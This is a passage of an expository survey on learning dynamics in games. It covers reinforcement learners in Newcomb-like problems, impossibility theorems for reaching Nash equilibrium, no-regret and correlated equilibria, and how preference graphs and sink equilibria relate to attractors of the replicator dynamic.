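*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that a simple learner comes to act as evidential decision theory recommends. The learner faces many Newcomb-like problems and always chooses the action that was followed by high rewards in similar cases. The average reward after an action estimates the expected payoff given that action, which is what evidential decision theory maximises. Suppose a full opaque box is worth 10, the transparent box is worth 5, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking only the opaque box then earns 9 on average and taking both earns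 5 + 1 = 6, so the learner comes to take one.

The result changes if the predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, not the outcome of the randomisation. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) studies this case for learners that estimate a value for each action, as in Q-learning. Suppose the learner takes one box with probability *p* and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box earns 10*p* on average, and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. At any fixed *p*, taking both is better by 5, so the learner keeps lowering *p* until it reaches zero and the payoff is 5, whereas a learner who always took one box would earn 10.

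The same thing happens when a learner in the prisoner's dilemma meets an exact copy that randomises separately. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating at the current probabilities, so the learner ends up defecting and earning 1, although it would earn 2 if it and its copy always cooperated.

Bell and colleagues' main theorem covers learners who almost always take an action with the highest estimated value in the long run, and whose estimates become correct if their probabilities settle. If such a learner's probabilities do settle, every action it still uses must be a best choice given those final probabilities. Philosophers call a policy with this property ratifiable. If some other action were better at the final probabilities, the learner would eventually estimate its value as higher and switch. When payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, at least one ratifiable policy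 always exists. If the environment is an opponent in a symmetric game who uses the same mixed strategy as the learner, the ratifiable policies are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria.

The second condition normally requires the learner to keep trying every action. Without that, only the actions still in use have to be equally good, which is true of any pure policy. A learner who starts by taking one box and never tries taking both can keep taking one box and earn 10, more than a thorough explorer earns.

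In some problems, randomising earns more than any fixed choice. In Death in Damascus, a problem by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and goes there. Survival is worth 10 and death nothing. If Death knows only your probabilities and chooses between the cities with those same probabilities, always going to one city earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average. The fair coin is also the only ratifiable policy.

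Whether a learner can find the even mix depends on how it explores. The simplest method takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, except for a small chance of trying another. A learner using this method never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge in this problem. While it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there, so its occasional trips to Aleppo do well and it switches to favouring Aleppo. The same process then sends it back to Damascus. With a 10% chance of exploring, it earns only 1.8 on average.

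A learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*) can mix evenly when its estimates are equal. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners found it reliably if *T* fell slowly. When *T* fell as a power of 1/*n*, the success rate showed a kink where the power was one half. This is probably because the random error in an average of *n* payoffs shrinks like 1/√*n*. If *T* shrinks faster than that, small errors in the estimates decide the choice, and the learner almost never mixes.

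Even this kind of learner sometimes cannot converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions equally. Close to that mix, whichever action the learner uses more also yields a higher payoff, so the learner moves away, and they proved that its probabilities almost surely never settle. They conjecture the same for a learner who plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same mixed strategy, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In their simulations, learners who explored at random cycled through the three actions, staying on each for longer and longer, much as the replicator dynamic does when losses are larger than wins.

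Learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem, because they compare the payoff of 10 from always taking one box with the 5 from always taking both. Bell and colleagues consider such methods promising in principle but find it unclear how practical they are. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead uses agents that choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over a set of possible environments.

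What an agent learns can also depend on who gives the reward. Oesterheld (2019) considered an agent that tries to earn a high score from an overseer, who scores the chosen action by estimating how good it is. If the overseer uses causal decision theory for this estimate, the agent may be rewarded for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if it would have learned to take one box when rewarded with the money itself.

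## Theorems on what learning cannot reach, and on averages over time

In three-player matching pennies, the learners in the last section kept circling the equilibrium, although the same exploration had made play settle down in the two-player game. A cleverer learning rule might do better, so theorists have asked whether any rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

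Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) shows that a large class of learning rules cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Best response, reinforcement and the replicator dynamic with separate roles are all uncoupled. A rule that used everyone's payoffs could compute an equilibrium and move towards it.

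Their theorem covers rules that change strategies smoothly and make small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially. No uncoupled rule of this kind reaches equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

One proof uses three-player matching pennies, with the coins relabelled so that player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, each player plays heads with probability 1/2.

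1. Raise player 3's payoff for playing heads against tails to 1.5 and leave all other payoffs alone. Player 3 is now indifferent only if player 1 plays heads 60% of the time, so in the new equilibrium player 1 is at 60% and the others are still at 50%.
2. A rule that reaches equilibrium in the new game must be at rest there. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 must also stand still at this profile in the original game.
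3. The same argument works for any probability near 50%. In the original game, then, a player who drifts away from 50% while the others stay there has no tendency to return.
4. An equilibrium can attract only if small patches of starting points shrink around it. Whether they do depends on the sum of the players' tendencies to correct their own deviations, and here that sum is zero.

Two populations playing hawk-dove had no attracting mixed state for a similar reason. The new argument holds whether or not players try to raise their payoffs, so the obstacle is their lack of information rather than poor reasoning.

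Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a player who knows the game belongs to such a family already knows something about the others' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

### Rules that may use everything

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on information. They considered all deterministic, continuous rules under which play that starts at a Nash equilibrium stays there. They say such a rule converges if some continuous function decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They proved that there is a two-player game, with three actions per player, in which no such rule converges.

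The equilibria of that game form a closed loop. A film stretched across the loop would pass through profiles that are not equilibria. A convergent rule would carry every point of the film towards the loop and leave the loop itself fixed, so the whole film would eventually lie inside a thin tube around the loop. But a film whose edge runs once around a tube cannot fit inside it without tearing. A continuous rule cannot tear the film, so no continuous rule can be convergent in this game.

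Much here depends on how convergence is defined. Suppose the edge of a disc consists of equilibria and every point inside moves straight up, more slowly near the edge. Every path from inside ends at an equilibrium on the upper edge. However, a tiny error at the bottom sends play all the way across the disc, and further tiny errors along the edge can bring it back to the bottom. Milionis and colleagues do not count this as convergence, and I think they are right, since players who make occasional small errors would never settle.

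The other weak point of the impossibility result is that it relies on a game with a continuous loop of equilibria, which requires exact coincidences among the payoffs that almost no games have. In a game without such coincidences, play converges under a rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium and slows to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. The preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) partly restores the impossibility for approximate equilibria. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it gives games in which no rule converges to the set of profiles where nobody can gain more than a tolerance of up to about 0.09. This result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, but it requires that play may stay at every approximate equilibrium.

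A rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is hardly learning, because someone has to find the equilibrium first. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes this objection precise. It shows that it is easy to check whether a given line through the space of mixed profiles contains an equilibrium, and to find it if so. Anyone who could compute the rule's direction at a single point could therefore find the equilibrium along that line. So computing even one step is as hard as finding an equilibrium, a problem for which computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

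Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, for every convergent rule, if each step were easy to compute in every game, finding equilibria would be easy too. The conjecture is not obvious, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. They also showed that a common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

### No-regret learning and mixed equilibria

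A player's regret is what the best fixed action would have earned over the whole history minus what the player actually earned. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round go to zero, whatever the opponents do. The standard family of such rules is follow-the-regularised-leader, described in the last section, in which players weigh accumulated payoff against a penalty for extreme probabilities.

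*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) uses the result that, in continuous time, the total regret of these rules never exceeds a constant set by the penalty. With the penalty that produces the replicator dynamic, the constant is ln *k* for a player with *k* actions. The total payoff of a player with two actions is therefore at most ln 2 (about 0.69) below that of the better action, however long the game lasts.

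This guarantee does not make play settle. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, proved that no mixed equilibrium can attract nearby paths under any rule in the family. The proof rules out equilibria that use every action by applying the earlier volume argument for two-population games to the space of accumulated payoffs. Equilibria that leave some actions unused need a longer argument. Only strict equilibria can attract nearby paths.

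This extends the earlier result for the replicator dynamic to rules under which an action's probability can reach zero and later recover.

### Anticipating the other players

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof assumes that players track only current strategies. Under higher-order rules, players track more, such as the direction in which the others' strategies are moving.

In the three-player game above, the replicator dynamic spirals away from equilibrium, and small deviations grow like e^(t/4). Suppose instead that each player projects the next player's current trend forward and responds to the projected strategy. If players estimate trends accurately and project between 1 and 4 units of time ahead, small deviations shrink. A shorter projection is too weak to turn the spiral inwards, and a longer one makes players overreact. The rule is still uncoupled, because no player uses another's payoffs.

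Optimistic learning applies this idea in separate rounds. It counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those from the round before, in effect assuming that the latest change will continue. For example, suppose two players in matching pennies shift probability in proportion to payoff differences, with a step size that makes them circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds. Their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per round under the ordinary rule but shrinks by about 0.5% per round under the optimistic rule.

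Computer scientists call this last-iterate convergence, because the latest strategies converge, not just their average. The 2022 preprint lists optimistic and related methods that provably achieve it in zero-sum games. Those proofs don't extend to games in general, and Biggar and colleagues still knew of no rule with easily computed steps that reaches equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

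### Searching at random

None of these impossibility theorems covers rules that let players randomise freely. Players could choose at random until they reach an equilibrium and then stop, but no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each knows only their own payoffs.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) solves this problem with a simple rule for games that have a pure equilibrium. A player repeats their action if no one changed action between the last two rounds and their own action is a best reply to the others'. Otherwise, they choose at random. Once the players have repeated a pure equilibrium, everyone stays with it. At any other repeated profile, at least one player is not playing a best reply, so that player chooses at random and the search starts again.

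In the stag hunt, two players following this rule take ten rounds on average to play the same equilibrium twice in a row. They are as likely to end up both hunting stag as both hunting hare, because the rule doesn't depend on how large the payoff from a best reply is.

Two rounds of memory are necessary. The following game, which Hart and Mas-Colell used to show this, gives player 1's payoff first.

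| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is both playing C. Players who remember only one round must repeat their action if it was a best reply, because as far as they can tell the other player is also best-replying and they are at an equilibrium. In every cell at least one player is best-replying, so at most one can switch. When only one player plays C, the other is best-replying and does not switch, so the players never both arrive at C.

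If every best reply is unique, one round of memory is enough for two players but not for more. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) confirms that it is not enough with more players for almost every combination of numbers of players and actions.

For mixed equilibria, *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a rule for players who see only their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent. The rule divides time into days of many rounds. A player uses one mixed strategy all day, except in occasional rounds when they choose an action at random. At the end of the day, the player compares each action's average payoff in the random rounds with the average payoff in the ordinary rounds. If some action did better by more than a fixed tolerance, the player randomly draws a new mixed strategy from a fine grid, and any strategy on the grid may come up. Otherwise the player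 keeps the old one.

With suitable settings, two such players are close to a Nash equilibrium at any late enough date with probability as near to one as desired. They may still leave it, since a player can start searching again after a run of misleading payoffs. The proof shows that players find an equilibrium much faster than they leave one. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that play converges with probability one in general finite games.

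With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the two-round rule needs about a million rounds to find the equilibrium. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of players under any uncoupled procedure. In their construction, two groups of players each have a private list of profiles they like, and a pure equilibrium exists only if some profile is on both lists. Checking whether the lists overlap can require one bit of communication for every profile. With 30 players and two actions each, that is over a billion bits. Each round of play conveys at most 30 bits, so the players need more than 35 million rounds.

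Foster and Young did not intend their rule to describe how people behave. The search results show that players can reach equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, but give little reason to expect a large group to do so within a reasonable time.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Averages over time are much easier to bring to an equilibrium if the equilibrium is of a weaker kind. Suppose a referee draws a pure profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying any instruction while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the instructions are independent.

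In hawk-dove, suppose the referee chooses hawk-dove, dove-hawk and dove-dove with probability 1/3 each. A player told to play hawk knows that the other will play dove, so obeying yields 2 and disobeying yields 1. A player told to play dove knows that the other is equally likely to play hawk or dove, so both actions yield 1/2 on average. Obeying is therefore always a best reply, and each player's average payoff is 1, twice that in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. No mixture of the game's Nash equilibria produces this distribution.

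Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. It requires only that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the referee's instruction. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the referee tells both players to play the same action, choosing each with probability 1/3. They always tie, and no fixed action does better on average against an opponent who plays all three equally often. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one, because a player told to play rock knows the opponent was told the same and would gain by switching to paper.

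A coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1, a loss −2 and a tie 0, and each action has a copy that always earns 0.2 less. If the players always choose the same copy as each other, with each of the three copies chosen a third of the time, both earn −0.2. A player who switched to any fixed action would earn at most −1/3, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

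When all players have no regret, their joint frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because no fixed action would have given any player a higher average payoff. To reach correlated equilibria, players must also have no regret of a finer kind, measured by comparing their average payoff with what they would have earned by replacing one particular action with another each time they used it.

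Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* uses this idea in a rule called regret matching. Suppose a hawk-dove player chose hawk in four of the first ten rounds, against three hawks and one dove. Choosing dove in those four rounds would have added 2 to their total payoff, or 0.2 per round averaged over the ten rounds. If their latest action was hawk, they now switch to dove with probability 0.2 divided by a fixed constant. With a constant of 5, they switch with probability 4% and otherwise repeat hawk.

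If everyone uses regret matching, the frequencies with which pure profiles are played approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, though they need not approach any single point in it. They either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or keep leaving the set, by ever smaller distances. In a later variant, from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, each player needs only their own past payoffs.

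Correlated equilibria are also much faster to reach than Nash equilibria. Hart and Mansour showed that the communication required grows only polynomially with the number of players. They suggest this is partly because correlated equilibria solve a finite list of linear inequalities, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function.

### Average play and actual play

In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learning brings the players' average strategies to a Nash equilibrium. In the long run, each player earns on average at least as much as the best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's average strategy, and so at least the value of the game. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, both must earn exactly the value. Neither could then do better with a fixed action against the other's average strategy, so the two averages form an equilibrium.

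Actual play can keep circling the equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues cite a proof that, in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost all paths of regularised learning in continuous time stay a fixed distance from that equilibrium. In discrete time, play moves away from it, but the average of play over time still converges to it. An observer who recorded only how often each action was played would conclude that rock-paper-scissors players had learned the equilibrium, although at many moments an opponent could predict their next action far better than chance.

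Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps drew attention to this distinction in the early 1990s. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Each plays the best reply to the other's past frequencies, a rule called fictitious play. If both start out believing that the other slightly favours B, both choose A. With suitable starting beliefs, they then both choose B, then both A, and so on forever. Each player's frequencies converge to one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they earn nothing in any round, whereas each would average 1/2 at the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps therefore required intended behaviour to converge, meaning the probabilities with which players are about to choose each action.

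Search rules also differ in whether they bring only players' frequencies close to equilibrium or their intended behaviour as well. In their 2006 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players with a long but finite recall of past actions can bring their frequencies close to a mixed equilibrium by finding a fixed cycle of pure actions with the right proportions and repeating it. In matching pennies, for example, a player who alternates heads and tails has the equilibrium frequencies but is completely predictable. To bring intended behaviour close to equilibrium as well, players need a memory that can store more than the most recent actions. Regret testing also brings intended behaviour close to equilibrium, because its players randomise each round.

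Abbadi and colleagues argue that regions of the strategy space are often more natural than single points for predicting what learners will do next. In games without a strict equilibrium, the candidates include regions built on sink equilibria, which are sets of pure profiles from which no single player can profitably deviate to a profile outside the set.

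## Theorems that use only the graph of pure profiles

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras argued in 2019 that when learning fails to reach a Nash equilibrium, the fault lies with the equilibrium concept, not with the learning, as theorists usually assume. They proposed that the meaning of a game is where its dynamics end, so theorists should try to predict the distribution of final outcomes that results from each distribution of starting points. As a shortcut they suggested the preference graph, a network of pure profiles with an arrow wherever one player gains by deviating alone. The graph leaves out mixed strategies and the size of payoffs, so the long run would be easy to predict if the graph determined the attractors. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that for the replicator dynamic the graph determines the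 attractors in several important classes of game but not in general.

In all these results, each player is a single learner or has a separate population, as owners and intruders did earlier.

### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published the following game in 1964 to show that fictitious play does not always lead to equilibrium. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
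|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1: B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: C | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Its preference graph has a dot for each of the nine pure profiles. An arrow connects any two profiles that differ in only one player's action, and it points to the profile that this player prefers. At AB, player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. Player 2 earns 2, the most possible against A. Player 1 earns 1 and would earn 2 by playing C, so an arrow leads to CB. Player 2 then prefers A, which leads to CA, and the next arrows lead to BA, BC, AC and back to AB.

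Each of these six profiles has exactly one outgoing arrow, which leads to the next profile in the loop. At the other three profiles both players choose the same action and earn nothing, so any switch by either player raises that player's payoff. This means that arrows lead out of these three profiles and none lead in. The six-profile loop is therefore the game's only sink equilibrium, meaning a set of pure profiles, connected by arrows, that no arrow leaves.

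In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix the three actions equally and earn 1 each. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic move away from it towards the loop, where the two payoffs add up to 3. Unlike in zero-sum games, the time-averaged strategies do not converge to the equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a proof by Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer that these averages approach a closed polygon instead of a point.

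James Jordan's three-player matching pennies game from the last section has a similar graph. If all three coins show the same side, every player wants to switch. The other six profiles form a loop, which is why the learners kept circling.

### Why the graph appeals

Every finite game has a sink equilibrium. If we follow the arrows from any profile, we eventually reach a set of profiles that we can move around in but cannot leave. If the set contains only one profile, that profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, so sink equilibria extend pure equilibria to games that have none. Mixed Nash equilibria also exist in those games, but finding them is probably hard, whereas the time needed to find the sink equilibria grows almost in proportion to the size of the payoff table. This advantage shrinks when a game has many players, because the table becomes enormous. Some large games have shorter descriptions,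 but for many kinds of short description, even basic questions about sink equilibria are intractable.

The graph also requires less information about the players. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, note that Shapley defined his game by how players rank their options, without a payoff table. A modeller often knows that someone prefers winning to losing but has to invent the payoffs.

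Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced sink equilibria in 2005 and used them to measure how much players lose when they never settle at an equilibrium. Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues later used the graph to rank game-playing programs. There may be no best program, because programs can beat each other in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. A random walk along the graph's arrows can still rank them. At each step, a randomly chosen player who can gain by switching picks one of their better replies at random. The walk always ends up in a sink equilibrium, and it produces a ranking because it spends more time at some profiles than at others.

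### What the graph settles

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink equilibrium. The proof takes three steps:

1. Every attractor contains at least one pure profile. The volume argument used earlier against mixed equilibria also rules out an attractor made up only of mixed profiles.
2. Suppose the attractor contains a pure profile that one player would gain by leaving. If only that player's probabilities vary, the replicator dynamic moves them all the way to the better action. A path can therefore start as near as we like to the first profile and end at the second, so the attractor must contain the second profile too.
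3. Repeating this along the arrows shows that the attractor contains every profile the arrows lead to, including a sink equilibrium.

Each attractor contains a sink equilibrium and attractors cannot overlap, so a game has at most as many attractors as sink equilibria. Before this proof, nobody knew whether the number of attractors was always finite. Abbadi and colleagues showed that an attractor also contains the span of any sink equilibrium in it, the set of mixed profiles that put weight only on the sink's pure profiles. If you can follow the arrows from any pure profile to any other, as in matching pennies, the only attractor is therefore the whole space.

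The graph's prediction can be weak. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a game in which player 2 has three columns, the second strictly dominates the third, and the arrows connect all six profiles. The third column dies out on every path that starts with all actions in use, yet the only attractor is the whole space. If the second column starts extremely rare, the third can become common before the second replaces it. Paths can therefore start arbitrarily close to the region where the third column is absent and move far away before returning.

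In three kinds of game, the graph settles the matter:

- **Closed subgames.** Allow each player only some of their actions, and suppose that any lone switch to a forbidden action loses. The span of the allowed profiles then draws in all nearby paths, because near it every forbidden action earns less than every allowed one by at least a fixed margin. Ritzberger and Weibull proved this for the replicator dynamic. Abbadi and colleagues extended it to the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family and proved the converse for games without ties. A strict equilibrium is the case in which each player has one allowed action.
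- **Weakly acyclic games.** In these games, some chain of better replies leads from every pure profile to a pure equilibrium. If there are no ties, the attractors of the replicator dynamic are exactly the strict equilibria. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* shows that among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are weakly acyclic approaches one as the number of players grows relative to the number of actions.
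- **Two-player zero-sum games.** These have a single sink equilibrium, and its span is the only attractor.

These results suggested two conjectures. The weaker one is that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in exactly one attractor. The stronger one adds that the attractors are exactly the spans of the sink equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved both.

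### Local sources

Their counterexamples rely on what they call a local source. Adding a third action, trap, to hawk-dove shows how one works. Trap does better than dove against a hawk but worse than dove against a dove.

| Payoff to the row | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove | Other plays trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trap | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

1. Start at dove-dove. Player 1 gains by switching to hawk, player 2 then gains by switching to trap, player 1 gains by returning to dove, and player 2 also gains by returning to dove. Dove-dove therefore belongs to a sink equilibrium. This sink contains seven of the nine profiles, all except hawk-hawk and trap-trap, which no arrow enters.
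2. Now suppose that nobody uses trap and that both players have the same small probability *x* of playing hawk. Both gain from hawk, so both probabilities rise at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*), as they did in a single population, and approach one half.
3. At that point, both players play hawk in a quarter of rounds. Since hawk-hawk is not in the sink, the path has left the sink's span. This happens however close to dove-dove the path begins, so the span is not an attractor.

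A small initial probability of trap, if it is the same for both players, does not prevent the escape, because trap earns less than the average throughout.

Dove-dove is part of the sink, but if players can use only hawk and dove, each would gain by switching to hawk. In general, a local source is a pure or mixed profile in the sink's span, together with a subgame that the span does not fully contain. In that subgame, all the actions a player uses earn the same payoff, and every unused action would earn strictly more. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that some path always leads from such a point out of the span.

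The attractor in this game contains the half-and-half mix of hawk and dove but not hawk-hawk, because all paths that start near hawk-hawk move away from it. Any set of pure profiles whose span includes the mix also has hawk-hawk in its span, so the attractor is not the span of any set of pure profiles.

To disprove the weaker conjecture, Biggar and Papadimitriou used a similar path to connect two separate sinks. Suppose three players each choose in or out, and all earn 1 if an odd number are in and nothing otherwise. The graph has no chain of arrows from all-out to all-in, because as soon as one player goes in, nobody gains by switching. But if all three have the same probability *w* of choosing in, it changes at the rate

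*w*′ = *w*(1 − *w*)(2*w* − 1)²

This is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 except at one half. One path therefore runs from all-out to the half-and-half mix, and another runs from that mix to all-in. An attractor that contains all-out must contain the mix, and therefore also all-in.

Two of the players also have a third action. The extra profiles make all-out part of one sink equilibrium and all-in part of another. Any attractor that contains the first sink then also contains the second. The two-player case needs a longer chain of paths between mixed points, because in a two-player game the arrows always connect a profile that both players want to leave with one that neither wants to leave.

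### Instability without a pure local source

In the hawk-dove example, the local source is a pure profile, so a careful search of the graph would find it. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game with three players and two actions each in which a search of the graph cannot find the local source. Player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom. While player 3 chooses top, the other two play matching pennies, with player 1 winning at front-left and back-right. Player 3 earns 1 from top if player 1 chooses back, 10 from bottom at front-left, and nothing otherwise.

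If players use only pure strategies, player 3 strictly gains by moving to bottom only when player 1 plays front and player 2 plays left. At front-left-bottom, player 2 prefers to switch to right, then player 1 prefers to switch to back, and then player 3 prefers to return to top. No arrow leads to back-left-bottom, and the other seven profiles are the only set smaller than the whole game that no arrow leaves.

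When players 1 and 2 mix equally, top earns player 3 an average of 1/2 and bottom earns 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, so player 3 shifts towards bottom. Players 1 and 2 are still mixing, so they are at back-left a quarter of the time when player 3 plays bottom. Play then reaches the one profile that no arrow enters. Abbadi and colleagues proved that this escape occurs under every learning rule in the follow-the-regularised-leader family, from starting points that use all actions and lie arbitrarily close to the span.

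The graph does not capture this because each arrow describes one player's reply to a definite choice by the others. When players mix, they reply to averages, and because they randomise separately, they sometimes produce combinations that no sequence of pure replies would reach.

Even when the preference graph correctly identifies the attractor, it may leave out important features of the long-run behaviour. Abbadi and colleagues present four games that have the same preference graph and differ in only one payoff. None has an attractor smaller than the whole space, but their replicator paths approach different parts of the boundary, and the motion becomes more complicated from one game to the next. They note that this matters for training AI systems from preferences, because two sets of numerical rewards that respect the same ranking can produce very different long-run behaviour.

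### Bringing payoff sizes back

Both groups of researchers repair the method by adding payoff sizes while still checking only pure profiles. Abbadi and colleagues start with a profile β and a different profile α. They work out how much each player would gain by switching alone from β to their own action in α, and add up the gains:

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [*u*ᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(β)]

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and β₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies in β. A set *H* of pure profiles is resilient to aggregate deviations if this sum is zero or less for every β in *H* and every α outside it. A single profile is resilient exactly when it is a pure Nash equilibrium. The sink in the hawk-dove example is not resilient, because at dove-dove each player would gain 1 by switching to hawk, so the sum is 2.

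In games without ties, the span of a resilient set draws in all nearby paths under the replicator dynamic. The proof follows the total probability *W* of the profiles outside *H*, which is zero exactly on the span. Let *x*α be the probability that the players' choices produce profile α. By the replicator equation,

*x*α′ = *x*α Σ *x*β Φ(β, α)

where the sum runs over all pure profiles β. Adding this up over every α outside *H* gives the rate of change of *W*, which has two parts. In the first part β is inside *H*, so resilience makes every term zero or negative. In the second part both profiles are outside *H*, so the total is at most a constant times *W*². Near the span *W* is small and *W*² is much smaller. If the sums Φ are strictly negative, the first part is of order *W*, so it outweighs the second and *W* falls to zero.

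If some of the sums are zero, the proof also uses the fact that, near any point of the span, each outside profile that matters is one losing deviation away from a far more likely profile in *H*. The resulting negative terms still outweigh the second part.

Shapley's loop passes the test. From AB, the sum is −2 towards AA, −1 towards BB and 0 towards CC, where player 1 would gain 1 and player 2 would lose 1. By symmetry, the other five profiles in the loop give the same three values.

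We can find resilient sets as easily as sink equilibria, by drawing a second graph with an arrow from β to α whenever Φ(β, α) is positive. A set is resilient if none of these arrows leaves it. Sometimes the only resilient set is the whole game. In the hawk-dove example, the new arrows lead from dove-dove to hawk-hawk and from there to trap-trap, so the test rules nothing out, although the true attractor is smaller.

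A set can attract without being resilient. Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a closed subgame in which one player would lose 3 by switching to a forbidden action and the other would gain 5 by switching to an allowed one. These changes sum to 2, so the subgame is not resilient, but it attracts because it is closed.

For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou have a less demanding condition called pseudoconvexity. It applies to each two-by-two block of profiles in which exactly three belong to the sink. At the profile diagonally opposite the missing one, the two players' gains from leaving must sum to zero or less. If every such block meets this condition, the span of the sink is an attractor. Closed subgames satisfy it automatically because they have no such blocks.

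Zero-sum games also satisfy the condition. In any two-by-two block of a zero-sum game, the players' total gain from leaving one corner is the negative of their total gain from leaving the opposite corner. Both players gain by leaving the missing profile, since its arrows lead into the sink, so the total at the opposite corner must be negative.

### Loops, and the open conjecture

Shapley's loop passes these tests only because its payoffs are balanced. Suppose player 1 earns 5 instead of 2 wherever the table shows a 2. Every arrow stays the same, but the sum from AB towards CC is now 4 − 1 = 3, so the loop is no longer resilient or pseudoconvex. It is still an attractor, because Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in their 2026 paper that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single loop is an attractor of the replicator dynamic whatever the payoff sizes. For Jordan's graph, the most general earlier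 result they knew of covered only a one-parameter family of games, and its proof was long and technical.

Other loops have arrows leading out of them, and whether they are stable depends on payoff sizes. The 2026 paper gives an efficient test for their stability. It also shows that a loop is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under the best-response dynamic, a continuous version of fictitious play in which strategies move straight towards the current best reply. Most stable loops of this kind are not attractors. They draw in many paths that start with all actions in use, but a path that starts with some actions missing can follow an arrow out.

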